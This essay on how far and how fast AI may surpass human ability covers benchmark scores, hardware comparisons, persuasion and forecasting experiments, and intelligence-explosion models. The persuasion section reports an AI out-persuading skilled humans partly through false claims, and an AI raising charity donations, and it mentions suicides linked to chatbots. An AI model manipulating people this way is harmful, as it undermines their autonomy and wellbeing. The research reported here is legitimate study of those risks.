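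ARC-AGI-3 is a test in which an AI plays unfamiliar games and has to work out the rules. People can solve all of the games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports in a revised version of its paper *ARC-AGI-3* that the best AI score was 0.5% when the test was released in March 2026. In July, Claude Opus 5, from the AI company Anthropic, scored 30.2%, according to the foundation's *Claude Opus 5*.

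Astra's September score depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, the information available to it as it works. The 62.7% figure is the one to compare with earlier scores. Both results date from the same day, so the difference between them is not progress over time.

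Neither test measures a crossing in AI Impacts' sense. Most people would score zero on FrontierMath Tier 4, and ordinary people can do everything in ARC-AGI-3, so gains on that test are mostly progress *towards* the human range. The designers also choose problems that current systems fail, so scores start low. But a rise from 5% to nearly 100% in fourteen months on such hard mathematics is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI always needs decades.

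One likely reason for the difference is that inputs now grow much faster. Between the 1950s and the early 2000s, roughly the period in which machines came to pass people at chess, the typical computer in Nordhaus's series became about seven million times as powerful. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute for AI has lately grown about tenfold a year. At that pace, it would grow by a factor of seven million in about seven years.

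This conversion is crude because it leaves out improvements in the chess programs themselves, which would make the total larger, and because other skills may need far more or far less than chess did. Even so, the decades in the table partly reflect how slowly computers improved at the time, so they are a poor guide to how many years a crossing would take today.

### Is the human range narrow?

Some people expect AI to cross the human range almost at once because they think the range is tiny. Slate Star Codex attributes the argument to Eliezer Yudkowsky. Measured by number of neurons, brain structure or the amount of evolution involved, the step from an ordinary person to Einstein is trivial compared with the enormous step from a mouse to a chimpanzee, though we tend to imagine the two as about equal. So if AI reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, it might match an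 ordinary person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day.

Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, agrees that human brains are very similar but rejects the inference, because the cleverest people may be better instances of the same design. She imagines a yard full of similar-looking rocket cars. Some do hundreds of miles an hour, and others barely crawl because of a broken fuel tank or some other fault. Someone building a first car from scratch, who has just got it to two miles an hour, should not expect it to reach rocket speed soon. Mending a broken rocket car might take an afternoon, but turning the homemade car into a rocket car might take two centuries, because nobody has yet done the design work.

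Harmful mutations could produce this sort of variation in people. New ones appear in every generation and natural selection removes them only gradually, so some people will always have more than others. If these mutations explain much of the variation in intelligence, we would see a wide range of ability no matter how hard it was to design a better brain. Grace acknowledges that the range would be more informative if the harm done by a typical mutation were closely related to the difficulty of designing a small improvement.

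A commenter suggested that computers, too, might quickly become better instances of a design they already have. Grace replied that this would require engineers to have a good design but to have built only broken copies of it, which would be strange in a field that receives so much effort. That reply seems right for a mature technology but less convincing for a new one, where a bug or a poor training method might hold a good design back for a while.

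Her argument removes a reason to expect AI to cross the range of human ability quickly, but it isn't evidence that the crossing will be slow. Her evidence for that is the decades that programs took to cross the human range in chess, draughts and Go. Alexander had found Yudkowsky's argument convincing until he saw data of this kind, and in the same Slate Star Codex post he goes through several ways to reconcile the argument with the data.

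The first is Grace's explanation from mutations, which he thinks leaves too much unexplained, since an ordinary person still seems far closer to Einstein than to a mouse. Another is that brains are not built for chess. He compares them to a powerful gaming computer that a child can use only for Minecraft. To do her homework, she has to build a hopelessly slow calculator out of Minecraft blocks. Bad chess players may make equally poor use of their brains, so a program can match the worst of them while still very weak and have a long way to go to reach the best.

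Alexander's example of driving suggests that this explanation is incomplete. Brains are built for the seeing and moving that driving relies on, so self-driving cars should have gone quickly from matching the worst human drivers to matching the best. But in 2017 they seemed to him to have been stuck between the two for some time.

He also considers that a machine may be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so its average falls somewhere in between. A self-driving car has quicker reflexes than any driver but may cope badly with ice. This surely happens, but he finds it odd that the average should fall within the human range so often. Part of the explanation may be that people mostly hold contests between humans and machines when the result is in doubt, as one of his readers points out, and not in tasks such as compiling spreadsheets.

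Alexander thinks the data fit best with the human range really being wide. He imagines a scale on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, a village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If AI gained four points a year, it would reach the chimpanzee after five years and Einstein 45 years later. As a very rough check, he looks at brain volume, which ran from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres in one sample of 46 men and runs from 275 to 500 in chimpanzees. The largest and smallest human brains in the sample differ by 450 cubic centimetres, nearly as much as the 550 between the smallest human brain and the largest chimpanzee brain. He doesn't put much weight on this, since brain size is a poor measure of intelligence.

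He notes that a wide human range is not entirely reassuring. If evolution got from something like a chimpanzee to Einstein in a short time, intelligence may be easy to scale up once the basic design works. He compares it to a hydrogen bomb, which is very hard to invent but easy to make bigger. In 2017 he thought AI wasn't progressing this way, because each better chess program or self-driving car took a lot of work. A large share of recent growth in effective compute has come simply from spending more on hardware, which is closer to making a bomb bigger, though each step is expensive.

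### How often technologies jump

A single breakthrough could also cause a very quick crossing, so it helps to know how often one breakthrough has transformed other technologies. AI Impacts calls an advance a discontinuity when it pushes some measure well above its previous trend, and expresses the size of the jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, a discontinuity in chess in 2007 equaled a little over five years of progress.

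Jumps of more than ten years' progress seem rare on measures that people care about. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reports around five verified cases and several other likely ones, though the search was unfinished. The count excludes cases where something goes from nothing to something, like the first scooter of a new brand.

Even AlexNet does not qualify. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* finds that its improvement was worth less than ten years of progress at the previous rate, though that rate is uncertain because it is based on only two years of results. In those two years, 2010 and 2011, every team in the ImageNet contest mislabelled at least a quarter of the pictures, and in 2012 every team except AlexNet's did so again.

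AGI could still be an exception, and AI Impacts considers several reasons to think so. Humans are vastly more successful than other apes in some ways, despite little evolutionary time between them, so perhaps a small improvement near the human level has huge effects. AI Impacts replies that evolution was not selecting for what people are now so good at, and that language and shared knowledge may explain more of our success than individual intelligence does. Intelligence might also depend on one simple idea that someone will suddenly find, but people have discovered many simple things before, and these seldom caused big jumps.

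A third argument is that developers could run a huge number of copies as soon as they had one AGI. AI Impacts points out that this is true of all software, and that a new program normally replaces one that was only slightly worse and already had many copies. That describes recent AI fairly well, since companies keep replacing widely used models with somewhat better ones. The pattern would not hold if a company kept several generations of progress to itself and then released them together.

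AI Impacts finds none of these arguments convincing but considers the question open. It also notes that if AI sped up its own development, this wouldn't strictly be a discontinuity, because each step would be only a little faster than the last.

Progress can be extremely fast without jumps. When the cost of computation was falling at 64% a year, it fell about 600-fold in a decade. AI Impacts measures jumps in years of past progress, so an advance in that period would have counted as a ten-year discontinuity only if it cut costs more than 600-fold at once.

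## How much room there is above human performance

How quickly machines pass people is a poor guide to how far past them machines can go. Chess is one of the few skills where we can measure both. In 2020 the top program was rated 676 points above the best human player ever. By the Elo formula, that player could expect a share of

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{676/400}} \approx 0.02$$

of the points, or about one in fifty. Thinking in general has no such scale, so arguments about the room above human performance usually start from the hardware.

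### The brain and the data centre

In the Google DeepMind interview, Legg calls the brain "a mobile processor" and compares it with a data centre in four ways:

| | Brain | Data centre | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 20 watts | 200 megawatts | 10 million |
| Weight | A few pounds | Several million pounds | About 1 million |
| Signal frequency | About 100 hertz | 10 billion hertz | 100 million |
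| Signal speed | 30 metres a second | 300 million metres a second | 10 million |

He concludes that the data centre is ahead by "six, seven, maybe eight orders of magnitude" on all four measures at once.

These figures support the claim that the limits on brains are biological and don't apply to machines, but they don't measure the difference in thinking ability. ENIAC, an American computer completed in 1945, exceeded the brain on all four measures. It drew about 150 kilowatts, weighed about 30 tons, ran at 100,000 cycles a second and sent signals along its wires at a large fraction of the speed of light, yet it could do little except calculate. Nobody had a program that would make it think, and Legg's ratios don't account for software.

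The ratios for power and weight mostly reflect the size of the building. The brains of ten million people together also use 200 megawatts, but nobody would call a city that size ten million times as intelligent as one resident. A data centre is like the city because it usually runs many copies of a model at once for different users, and each copy uses only a small share of the power.

The ratio for signal speed ignores distance. A signal moving at 30 metres a second crosses 0.1 metres of brain in about 3.3 milliseconds. Light crosses a 300-metre data centre in one microsecond. The data centre's advantage in crossing time is therefore

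$$\frac{0.1/30}{300/(3\times 10^{8})} \approx 3{,}300,$$

not ten million. A system that fits into a two-metre cabinet would have an advantage of about 500,000, but only a cabinet's worth of power. So a machine can't have all of Legg's advantages in full at the same time, since it has to spread out to use the power and its signals take longer as it spreads.

The largest ratio, for frequency, compares things that do different work. The brain makes up for slow signals by using billions of neurons in parallel, while a large language model performs billions of arithmetic operations to produce a single word. The gap is much smaller, though still large, if we compare finished work. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that skilled debaters took about 95 seconds to produce a 54-word reply. AI systems gave 294-word replies after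 less than a second, which makes them at least 500 times as fast per word.

The value of all that power also depends on how efficiently computers use it compared with brains. Comparing them requires knowing how many operations a brain performs each second, and estimates differ by several powers of ten, partly because people disagree about what counts as an operation. Recent AI chips use roughly 1,000 watts and perform about $10^{15}$ operations a second, so a 200-megawatt data centre could power about 200,000 of them if it used no power for cooling.

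| Brain's operations a second, if they number | Brain's efficiency relative to the chip | Brains the data centre would match |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{13}$ | Half | 20 million |
| $10^{15}$ | 50 times | 200,000 |
| $10^{17}$ | 5,000 times | 2,000 |

One view is that the brain is nearly as energy-efficient as physics allows, because food was scarce for most of human history and natural selection strongly favoured brains that used little energy. The opposing view is that physics allows far greater efficiency. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules at body temperature. A brain that performs $10^{15}$ operations a second on 20 watts uses about seven million times that much energy per operation. But one operation in a brain may do far more than erase a bit, and sending a reliable signal along a nerve also takes much more energy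 than the minimum, so this comparison makes the brain look less efficient than it is. Genewein and colleagues leave the question open, but they list as a disadvantage of digital systems that analogue computation could in principle use less energy.

The brain's efficiency has more bearing on how much energy machine intelligence would need than on how capable it could become. A crane can lift more than a muscle without being more efficient, and a machine could likewise outthink a perfectly efficient brain by using more power.

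### Speed, memory and copies

Genewein and colleagues list several advantages of digital systems that grow as computers improve. Current language models can already take in several books in seconds, and they have memorised large parts of the internet. Because an AI is a program with stored data, its operators can also pause it, back it up, copy it or move it to a better computer.

Copies of an AI can share what they learn directly because of how neural networks are trained. When a network learns from an example, the training software works out a small adjustment to each of the network's internal numbers. If identical copies are trained on different examples, the software can average their adjustments and apply the result to all of them. People, by contrast, have to put what they have learned into words, and then someone else has to understand it.

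This sharing has limits. Genewein and colleagues note that a record of another agent's decisions may not be enough to learn how to make them. The record may leave out what that agent knew at the time, so a copy could imitate an action without learning when it works.

Genewein and colleagues also discuss Neil Lawrence's argument that slow communication has been good for people. We can express only a small part of what we think, so we have had to form deep models of the world and of each other to make ourselves understood. Machines that exchange huge amounts of data might never need such models and so might never form them. Today's AI systems seem to pick up many human abstractions from human writing, but Genewein and colleagues think it is unclear whether that is enough.

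Genewein and colleagues, who think that millions of fast human-level systems would together amount to superintelligence, also estimate how quickly such numbers could become affordable. Even if spending on hardware stopped growing, better chips and software would cut the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work at least fourfold a year. Work that costs $C_0$ today would then cost

$$C_n = \frac{C_0}{4^n}$$

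after $n$ years. A job that now takes $1 billion of computing would take about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They also cite a rough estimate that the number of AI systems in operation could grow 25-fold a year, which would turn 1,000 copies into more than 15 million in three years. Both calculations would be too optimistic if better AI systems need much more computing power each, as Genewein and colleagues acknowledge they might.

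Working in large numbers helps more with some problems than with others. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played a game of chess over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move with advice from several strong young players. He won after a hard fight. A crowd can search a library quickly by dividing up the shelves, but it can divide up the choice of a chess move much less easily. AI copies would have an advantage over Kasparov's opponents because each could think far more between moves. But according to Genewein and colleagues, today's models soon stop improving when given more time to think.

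Thinking faster doesn't speed up everything else. A study of ageing in mice takes as long as the mice take to age, unless someone can simulate them well enough. Such delays make it difficult to meet the minimum standard for superintelligence in *From AGI to ASI*, which requires a system to finish in about one year what would take a large group of experts ten. If the experts spend two of those ten years waiting for mice to age, thinking faster can't bring the total down to one. The system would have to find an experiment that gives an answer sooner.

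### Limits that apply to any intelligence

More computing power does surprisingly little for a program that simply checks every possibility. In a typical chess position, a player has about 30 legal moves, so looking $d$ turns ahead means examining about $30^d$ positions. With ten million times the computing power, the program could look only

$$\frac{\ln 10^7}{\ln 30} \approx 4.7$$

turns further ahead. Real chess programs do much better because they ignore most moves and concentrate on the promising ones. Genewein and colleagues say that brute-force search fails in virtually every realistic domain, and that the big improvements have come from better ways of searching. Legg's ratios therefore matter a lot to someone who already has a good method and very little to someone who doesn't.

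Genewein and colleagues think that even a superintelligence could never play provably perfect chess, because there are too many possible games to check. This hardly matters in practice, since programs already play superbly on modest computers. Similarly, no known method can always find the shortest route through a large number of stops in a reasonable time, but delivery companies can find very good routes without proving that they are the best. So we can't learn much about how far machines could surpass people from a proof that perfection is out of reach. Genewein and colleagues suspect that for many problems the only way to learn how good an approximate method can be is to find it and run it.

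In some tasks, people are already close to the best possible performance. In 2007 a team led by Jonathan Schaeffer proved that draughts ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake. The best human players already drew most of their games against each other, so even a perfect machine has little room to do better against them. Chess is played on the same board but has turned out to leave plenty of room above the best human players. It would have been hard to predict this difference between the two games.

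Another limit is the information in the available data. Suppose someone has to estimate how often a bent coin lands heads. If the true frequency is $p$ and they see $n$ tosses, their typical error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

or about 5 percentage points after 100 tosses if the coin is nearly fair. To halve the error they need 400 tosses, and being cleverer is no substitute for the extra 300. A cleverer observer might, however, think of measuring the bend. Intelligence can help people find better evidence even when they have already learned all they can from the evidence in front of them.

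AIXI is a theoretical model of a perfect learner. It considers every explanation of its observations that a computer could in principle simulate, gives simpler ones more weight, and updates those weights as evidence comes in. No other method makes fewer prediction mistakes on average across all such possible worlds. But no computer can run AIXI, and Genewein and colleagues say that brute-force approximations need rapidly growing computing power for each equal gain in intelligence. The model shows that learning has an upper limit, but not how far below it people are.

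The same is true of the physical limits they list, such as the speed of light and the maximum amount of information that fits into a given space. They say it is hard to work out from these limits whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or restore the climate.

### People with their tools

Legg compares machines with unaided people. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think this is the wrong comparison for AI. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that human intelligence is special because people can use tools, including other intelligences. They see no useful sense in which "AI is more intelligent than people acting with the help of AI". *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, quotes this passage.

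Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal technologies, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that they would ideally have called the essay "AI as Technology". They accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable, but reject the picture of it as a separate species that overtakes humans on a single scale of intelligence. They think power, the ability to change one's environment, is what matters, and they expect people and organisations to keep most of it. More and more human work would then consist of controlling AI.

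The critique objects that their claim about intelligence is true by construction. Any improvement in AI also improves the team of person and AI, because the person can always accept the AI's answer. The team need never do worse than the AI alone, even if the person contributes nothing. A more informative test is how much better the team does than the AI alone. In chess, according to the critique, the team no longer does any better. Kasparov promoted teams of humans and computers from 1998 and was still arguing in 2017 that they beat the best programs, but the critique says the human stopped helping around 2013.

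Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a human adds little to a chess program, and attribute this to how slow humans are. They think that in many other activities, the main obstacle is randomness in the world, which they call "irreducible error", and that trained people already do about as well as anyone could.

In reply, the critique gives the example of predicting protein structures. Accuracy had been stuck at about 40% before AlphaFold reached about 90%, and slowness had not been the obstacle. The example is even stronger than the critique suggests, because the researchers stuck at 40% had computers and programs of their own. AlphaFold therefore outperformed people using the tools they had at the time, though not people who can use AlphaFold itself.

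In many workplaces, the best arrangement still seems to be people working with AI. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, once said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outdo them. Nine years later, Prospect magazine reported that the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, was using more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, and had 55% more radiologists than when Hinton spoke. He has since withdrawn the prediction. Staff numbers are only weak evidence of AI's ability, though, because they also depend on how many scans patients need and who is legally responsible for a diagnosis.

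We should compare AI alone with people who use AI if we want to know whether people will remain useful. But to measure how far machines can exceed human ability, we have to hold the tools people use fixed, as Genewein and colleagues do when they limit their experts to 2010 technology.

Even with the tools held fixed, Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about randomness implies that AI has little room to outperform trained people in some important activities. They therefore predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

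### Persuasion

The best evidence on persuasion comes from Hackenburg and colleagues, who work mainly at the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Between October 2025 and May 2026 they ran four experiments with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people as targets of persuasion. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing these participants with others who had chatted about something non-political.

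| Human persuaders | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, and the best of them could win £1,000. In coaching, they practised against the AI and could see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Even so, their improvement was small enough to be due to chance. The researchers also estimated each human's persuasiveness separately in the first two experiments, and none of the 318 estimates was above the AI average.

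These results are evidence against the idea that trained people are near the limit of persuasion in general. But the reason for AI's lead fits Narayanan and Kapoor's point about speed. When the researchers limited AI to roughly the length and pace of the coached debaters' messages, its lead over them disappeared. Unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for restricted AI. Making more claims was associated with more persuasion, and false claims seemed to persuade about as well as true ones.

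So AI won mostly by saying more in the same time. This resembles Jennings's "super-equipped" intelligence, which outdoes people through greater resources rather than a different kind of thinking. The distinction makes little difference to anyone who has to argue against the AI, since nobody outside an experiment has a reason to slow it down. Even when slowed, it matched some of the best debaters in the world.

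The fourth experiment came closer to testing whether an AI can get people to act against their own interest, which is different from changing their opinion on a policy. Participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm with years of experience raising money for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

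Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected in their essay to a similar test from an earlier study, in which people could give up a £20 bonus to charity. They pointed out that people often give to charity voluntarily, so the result needn't show whether AI could talk someone into something dangerous. The same objection applies to £1. Their prediction therefore survives, but only because it is narrow and leaves out most of what advertisers, charities and political campaigns try to do. Their guide appeared before the experiments began, so it doesn't respond to the results.

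*AI is Not Normal Technology* treats the prediction as already failing, partly because people have linked several suicides to conversations with chatbots. If the chatbots did contribute, these cases are evidence that AI can influence people to seriously harm themselves. They don't show whether AI is better at this than a trained person, which is what the prediction is about.

The effects also faded. When the researchers recontacted participants from the first three experiments after five to ten months, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months. All the conversations were in text and between strangers, so a trusted friend, or a good speaker in the same room, might do better than the debaters.

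The human persuaders also had no AI help during the conversations, because the researchers disabled copying and pasting. A debater who could paste in the AI's replies would presumably have done as well as the AI. That would satisfy Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about people acting with AI, even though the debater would have contributed nothing to the arguments.

### Forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor have a stronger case on forecasting, where some error really is unavoidable. Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event has a true probability $p$ and the forecaster says $q$, the expected score is

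$$(q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The forecaster can reduce $(q-p)^2$ to zero by stating the right probability, but cannot reduce $p(1-p)$. Suppose that $p$ is 0.8 and a good human forecaster says 0.7. The human's expected score is 0.17 and a perfect forecaster's is 0.16, so on questions like this even a superintelligence would barely beat a competent person.

The "true" probability of an event often depends on what information is available. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give an example elsewhere in their essay. In early 2025, astronomers thought the asteroid YR4 had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The uncertainty came from imprecise measurements, and further measurements removed it. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with the risk of nuclear war, where they think more observation would help much less.

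Elections seem to be somewhere in between. Some voters haven't made up their minds, but polls also miss things that a better-informed forecaster could find out. An AI that could read every local newspaper in a country, which no person has time to do, might know enough to turn a 60% forecast into a 90% one.

The evidence on forecasting is thinner than the evidence on persuasion. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites the Forecasting Research Institute's finding that language models have overtaken the median member of the public at forecasting. The models were still about 20% behind superforecasters, people with exceptionally good records, but the institute's straight-line projection showed them catching up by mid-2027. On those figures, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction still holds, because AI had not yet matched the best human forecasters, let alone clearly beaten a team of them. The projection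 also assumes that progress continues at the same rate, but progress would slow if superforecasters are already close to the limit of how accurate forecasts can be.

Even if AI catches up with trained people on schedule, Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right that those people are near the limit. In that case, AI should match them and then improve very little. If it keeps improving well beyond them, much of the error that seemed irreducible was due to human limitations.

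## Machines that design machines: the feedback argument

A skill can have a lot of room above the human level and still improve slowly, as lifting did for two thousand years. Someone who defends claim C, that human-level AI will quickly become superintelligent, therefore needs a reason to expect fast progress. The usual reason is that AI research is mental work, so AI that can do this work can help people build better AI, which can help more with the next round. This feedback loop is also called recursive self-improvement. If each round of improvement comes faster than the last, the loop is an intelligence explosion. But the loop can also run without causing an explosion, for instance if each round brings much smaller gains than the one before.

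### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. He then reasoned roughly like this:

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any person could.
3. So there would be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

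Step 2 follows from step 1 and the definition. Step 3 needs further argument, although Good thought it "unquestionably" true. Chalmers supplies part of that argument. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and it can design better machines than people can, then it can design a machine better than itself, which gives one improvement. For an explosion, Good must also assume that each new machine is a better designer than the last, by enough to stop the gains from shrinking, and he gives no argument for this.

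He also compares the machine with individuals, but teams build modern AI systems. A machine could be better than each engineer at a company without being better than all of them working together. Many copies of the machine might together outperform the team, but that is a further assumption.

Good's reasoning starts from a machine that is already far above human level, and he relied on a guess about costs to get there from human level. B. V. Bowden had said there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since people can already make human brains by having children. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost. This looks optimistic now, because effective compute for AI has been doubling more than three times a year, and no single year has brought an improvement as large as the step from human-level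 to ultraintelligent.

Good's three steps also leave out how long it takes to design and build each machine. Even if all three are correct, they support claim B, that AI will go on to become superintelligent, but not claim C.

### Chalmers's version

Chalmers divides the argument into smaller steps, which makes it easier to see where it could fail. His "equivalence premise" is that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human. His extension premise is that this will lead to AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and his amplification premise is that this will in turn lead to AI far more intelligent than any human.

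To support the extension premise, Chalmers argues that human-level AI will probably come from an "extendible" method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because people can't make their children more intelligent by getting better at conceiving them. Copying a brain in software may not be extendible either, since beyond some point a more accurate copy is no more intelligent. Machine learning, the method behind today's AI, looks more promising because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Chalmers assumes that such improvements would keep working past the human level, but they might not if the abstraction barrier that Genewein and colleagues discuss exists.

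The amplification premise depends on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considers this the most crucial assumption. Suppose each AI designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself. After 49 generations, intelligence has grown more than a hundredfold, because $1.1^{49} \approx 107$. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%, even though each AI still improves on the last.

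Chalmers defends the thesis by saying that fairly small differences in people's design ability seem to make a big difference to what they design. His example is Alan Turing, whose abilities led to the computer, whereas an average person's would have led to nothing important. This is weak evidence, because Turing is a famous success and he relied on the work of many other mathematicians and engineers.

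Even if the thesis is true, it gives only the number of generations needed to reach superintelligence. At two years each, 49 generations take 98 years, and at one month each they take about four years. To conclude that superintelligence would arrive "soon after", Chalmers also assumes that these AI systems will run on hardware much faster than the brain.

He credits the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff with an argument from 1985 that makes the role of speed clearer. Suppose computers double in speed with every two years of research, and AI takes over the research. Once the first doubling is complete, the AI researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. All the doublings together take

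$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years}.$$

This works only if every doubling takes the same amount of thought, and if nothing except thinking takes any time. Both assumptions are doubtful.

Chalmers sorts the possible obstacles to an intelligence explosion into three groups. The structural obstacles are that intelligence may have an upper limit near ours, that people may be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves, and that returns may diminish. There would be a correlation obstacle if, for example, AI kept getting better at programming without getting much better at science or at making peace. The third group, defeaters, includes war, active prevention, a lack of motivation, and shortages of energy or money. AI systems might also decline to build successors because their designers made them that way or because they conclude it isn't in their interests.

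The distinction matters because strongly diminishing returns would prove Chalmers wrong, but a defeater such as a permanent ban on AI research would not. He keeps the list of defeaters short because a prediction that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it would be almost empty. He thinks motivation is the most likely defeater, though he isn't sure anyone could keep up active prevention indefinitely. When he discussed the subject at West Point, the US military academy, the consensus was that the government wouldn't try, for fear that a foreign power would build such systems first.

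### Returns on reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats the proportionality thesis as a question about how large a return an AI gets on the work it invests. An AI can put its work into better algorithms or more computing power, which increase the amount of work it can do. He introduces the question with the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942, but says he isn't arguing by analogy.

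When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The reaction grows if each neutron leads on average to more than one new neutron, and dies out if it leads to fewer than one. In Enrico Fermi's Chicago reactor, the average was 1.0006. The reaction doubled every two minutes and grew about 16,000-fold in the 28 minutes before his team shut it down. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out after a delay, and the reaction couldn't keep growing without them. With an average of 1.0006 from the immediate neutrons alone, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

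The same return of 1.0006 can thus produce very different speeds, depending on how long each round takes. If reinvested AI work has a return above one, AI will keep improving for as long as that lasts, but claim C also requires short rounds.

In the first of three possibilities Yudkowsky describes, a "fizzle", each equal step in performance needs exponentially more computing power. Suppose a million hours of work produces a gain worth only 14 more hours, which is about the natural logarithm of a million. Reinvesting those 14 hours adds almost nothing. In the second, "combustion", the return is slightly above one. People have reinvested their discoveries for many decades and the world economy has grown roughly exponentially, so AI might do the same, with growth speeding up gradually as AI does more of the work. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Robin Hanson, who has predicted that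 the economy would eventually take between a month and a year to double.

In the "explosion" scenario, the return is well above one and the rounds are short. Yudkowsky argues that economic history is a poor guide because people have never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas AI could improve its own equivalents of these. He also argues that human evolution doesn't seem to have needed exponentially more natural selection for each improvement in intelligence.

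He calls his summary of the evolutionary evidence "incredibly oversimplified", and something that was easy for natural selection may still be hard for engineers. The argument about brains is stronger. It gives a reason to expect a higher return than people have had so far, but no estimate of how much higher.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expresses the question as a ratio:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}.$$

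Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort put into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. As AI does more of the research, optimisation power grows with the AI's own ability. Progress then speeds up if recalcitrance stays the same or falls, but slows down if recalcitrance rises fast enough to outweigh the growing effort.

The ratio holds by definition, since recalcitrance is effort divided by the progress it produces. We can't use it to predict whether there will be an intelligence explosion without specifying how effort and recalcitrance change as AI improves.

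### A growth equation

Several recent models do specify this. They adapt an equation from the economist Charles Jones, according to Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. To avoid having to measure intelligence, they let $A$ stand for the efficiency of AI software. Suppose that AI does all AI research, on a fixed amount of hardware. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so the number of researchers grows in proportion to $A$. The equation is then

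$$\frac{dA}{dt} = k\,A^{1+\lambda-\beta}.$$

The constant $k$ sets the initial speed. The parameter $\lambda$ measures the return to parallel effort. If $\lambda$ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, but if it is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work. The parameter $\beta$ measures how fast ideas get harder to find.

If we divide both sides by $A$, we get the growth rate as a proportion of the current level:

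$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = k\,\frac{A^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}.$$

This is a version of Bostrom's ratio with definite quantities in it. The top is research effort, and the bottom is the difficulty of improving the software by a given percentage. Growth speeds up if the top rises faster than the bottom, which happens when

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}$$

is greater than 1. At exactly 1 growth is exponential, and below 1 it slows down. If $\lambda = 1$, then $r$ is the number of times software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research effort. (Ord uses the letter $r$ for the whole exponent, $1+\lambda-\beta$, which crosses 1 at the same point but otherwise has different values.)

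Whenever $A$ doubles, the next doubling takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the last. With $\lambda = 1$ and a first doubling of 12 months, the times are:

| Doubling | $r=0.5$ | $r=0.8$ | $r=1$ | $r=1.2$ | $r=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 24 months | 14.3 months | 12 months | 10.7 months | 8.5 months |
| Third | 48 months | 17 months | 12 months | 9.5 months | 6 months |
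| First ten together | 1,023 years | 25 years | 10 years | 6.3 years | 3.3 years |

At $r = 2$, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before, so even infinitely many doublings would take only

$$\frac{12}{1-0.707} \approx 41 \text{ months}.$$

At $r = 0.5$, each doubling takes twice as long as the last. There is still a feedback loop, because AI does all the research and each improvement helps with the next, but making the software a thousand times as efficient takes a thousand years.

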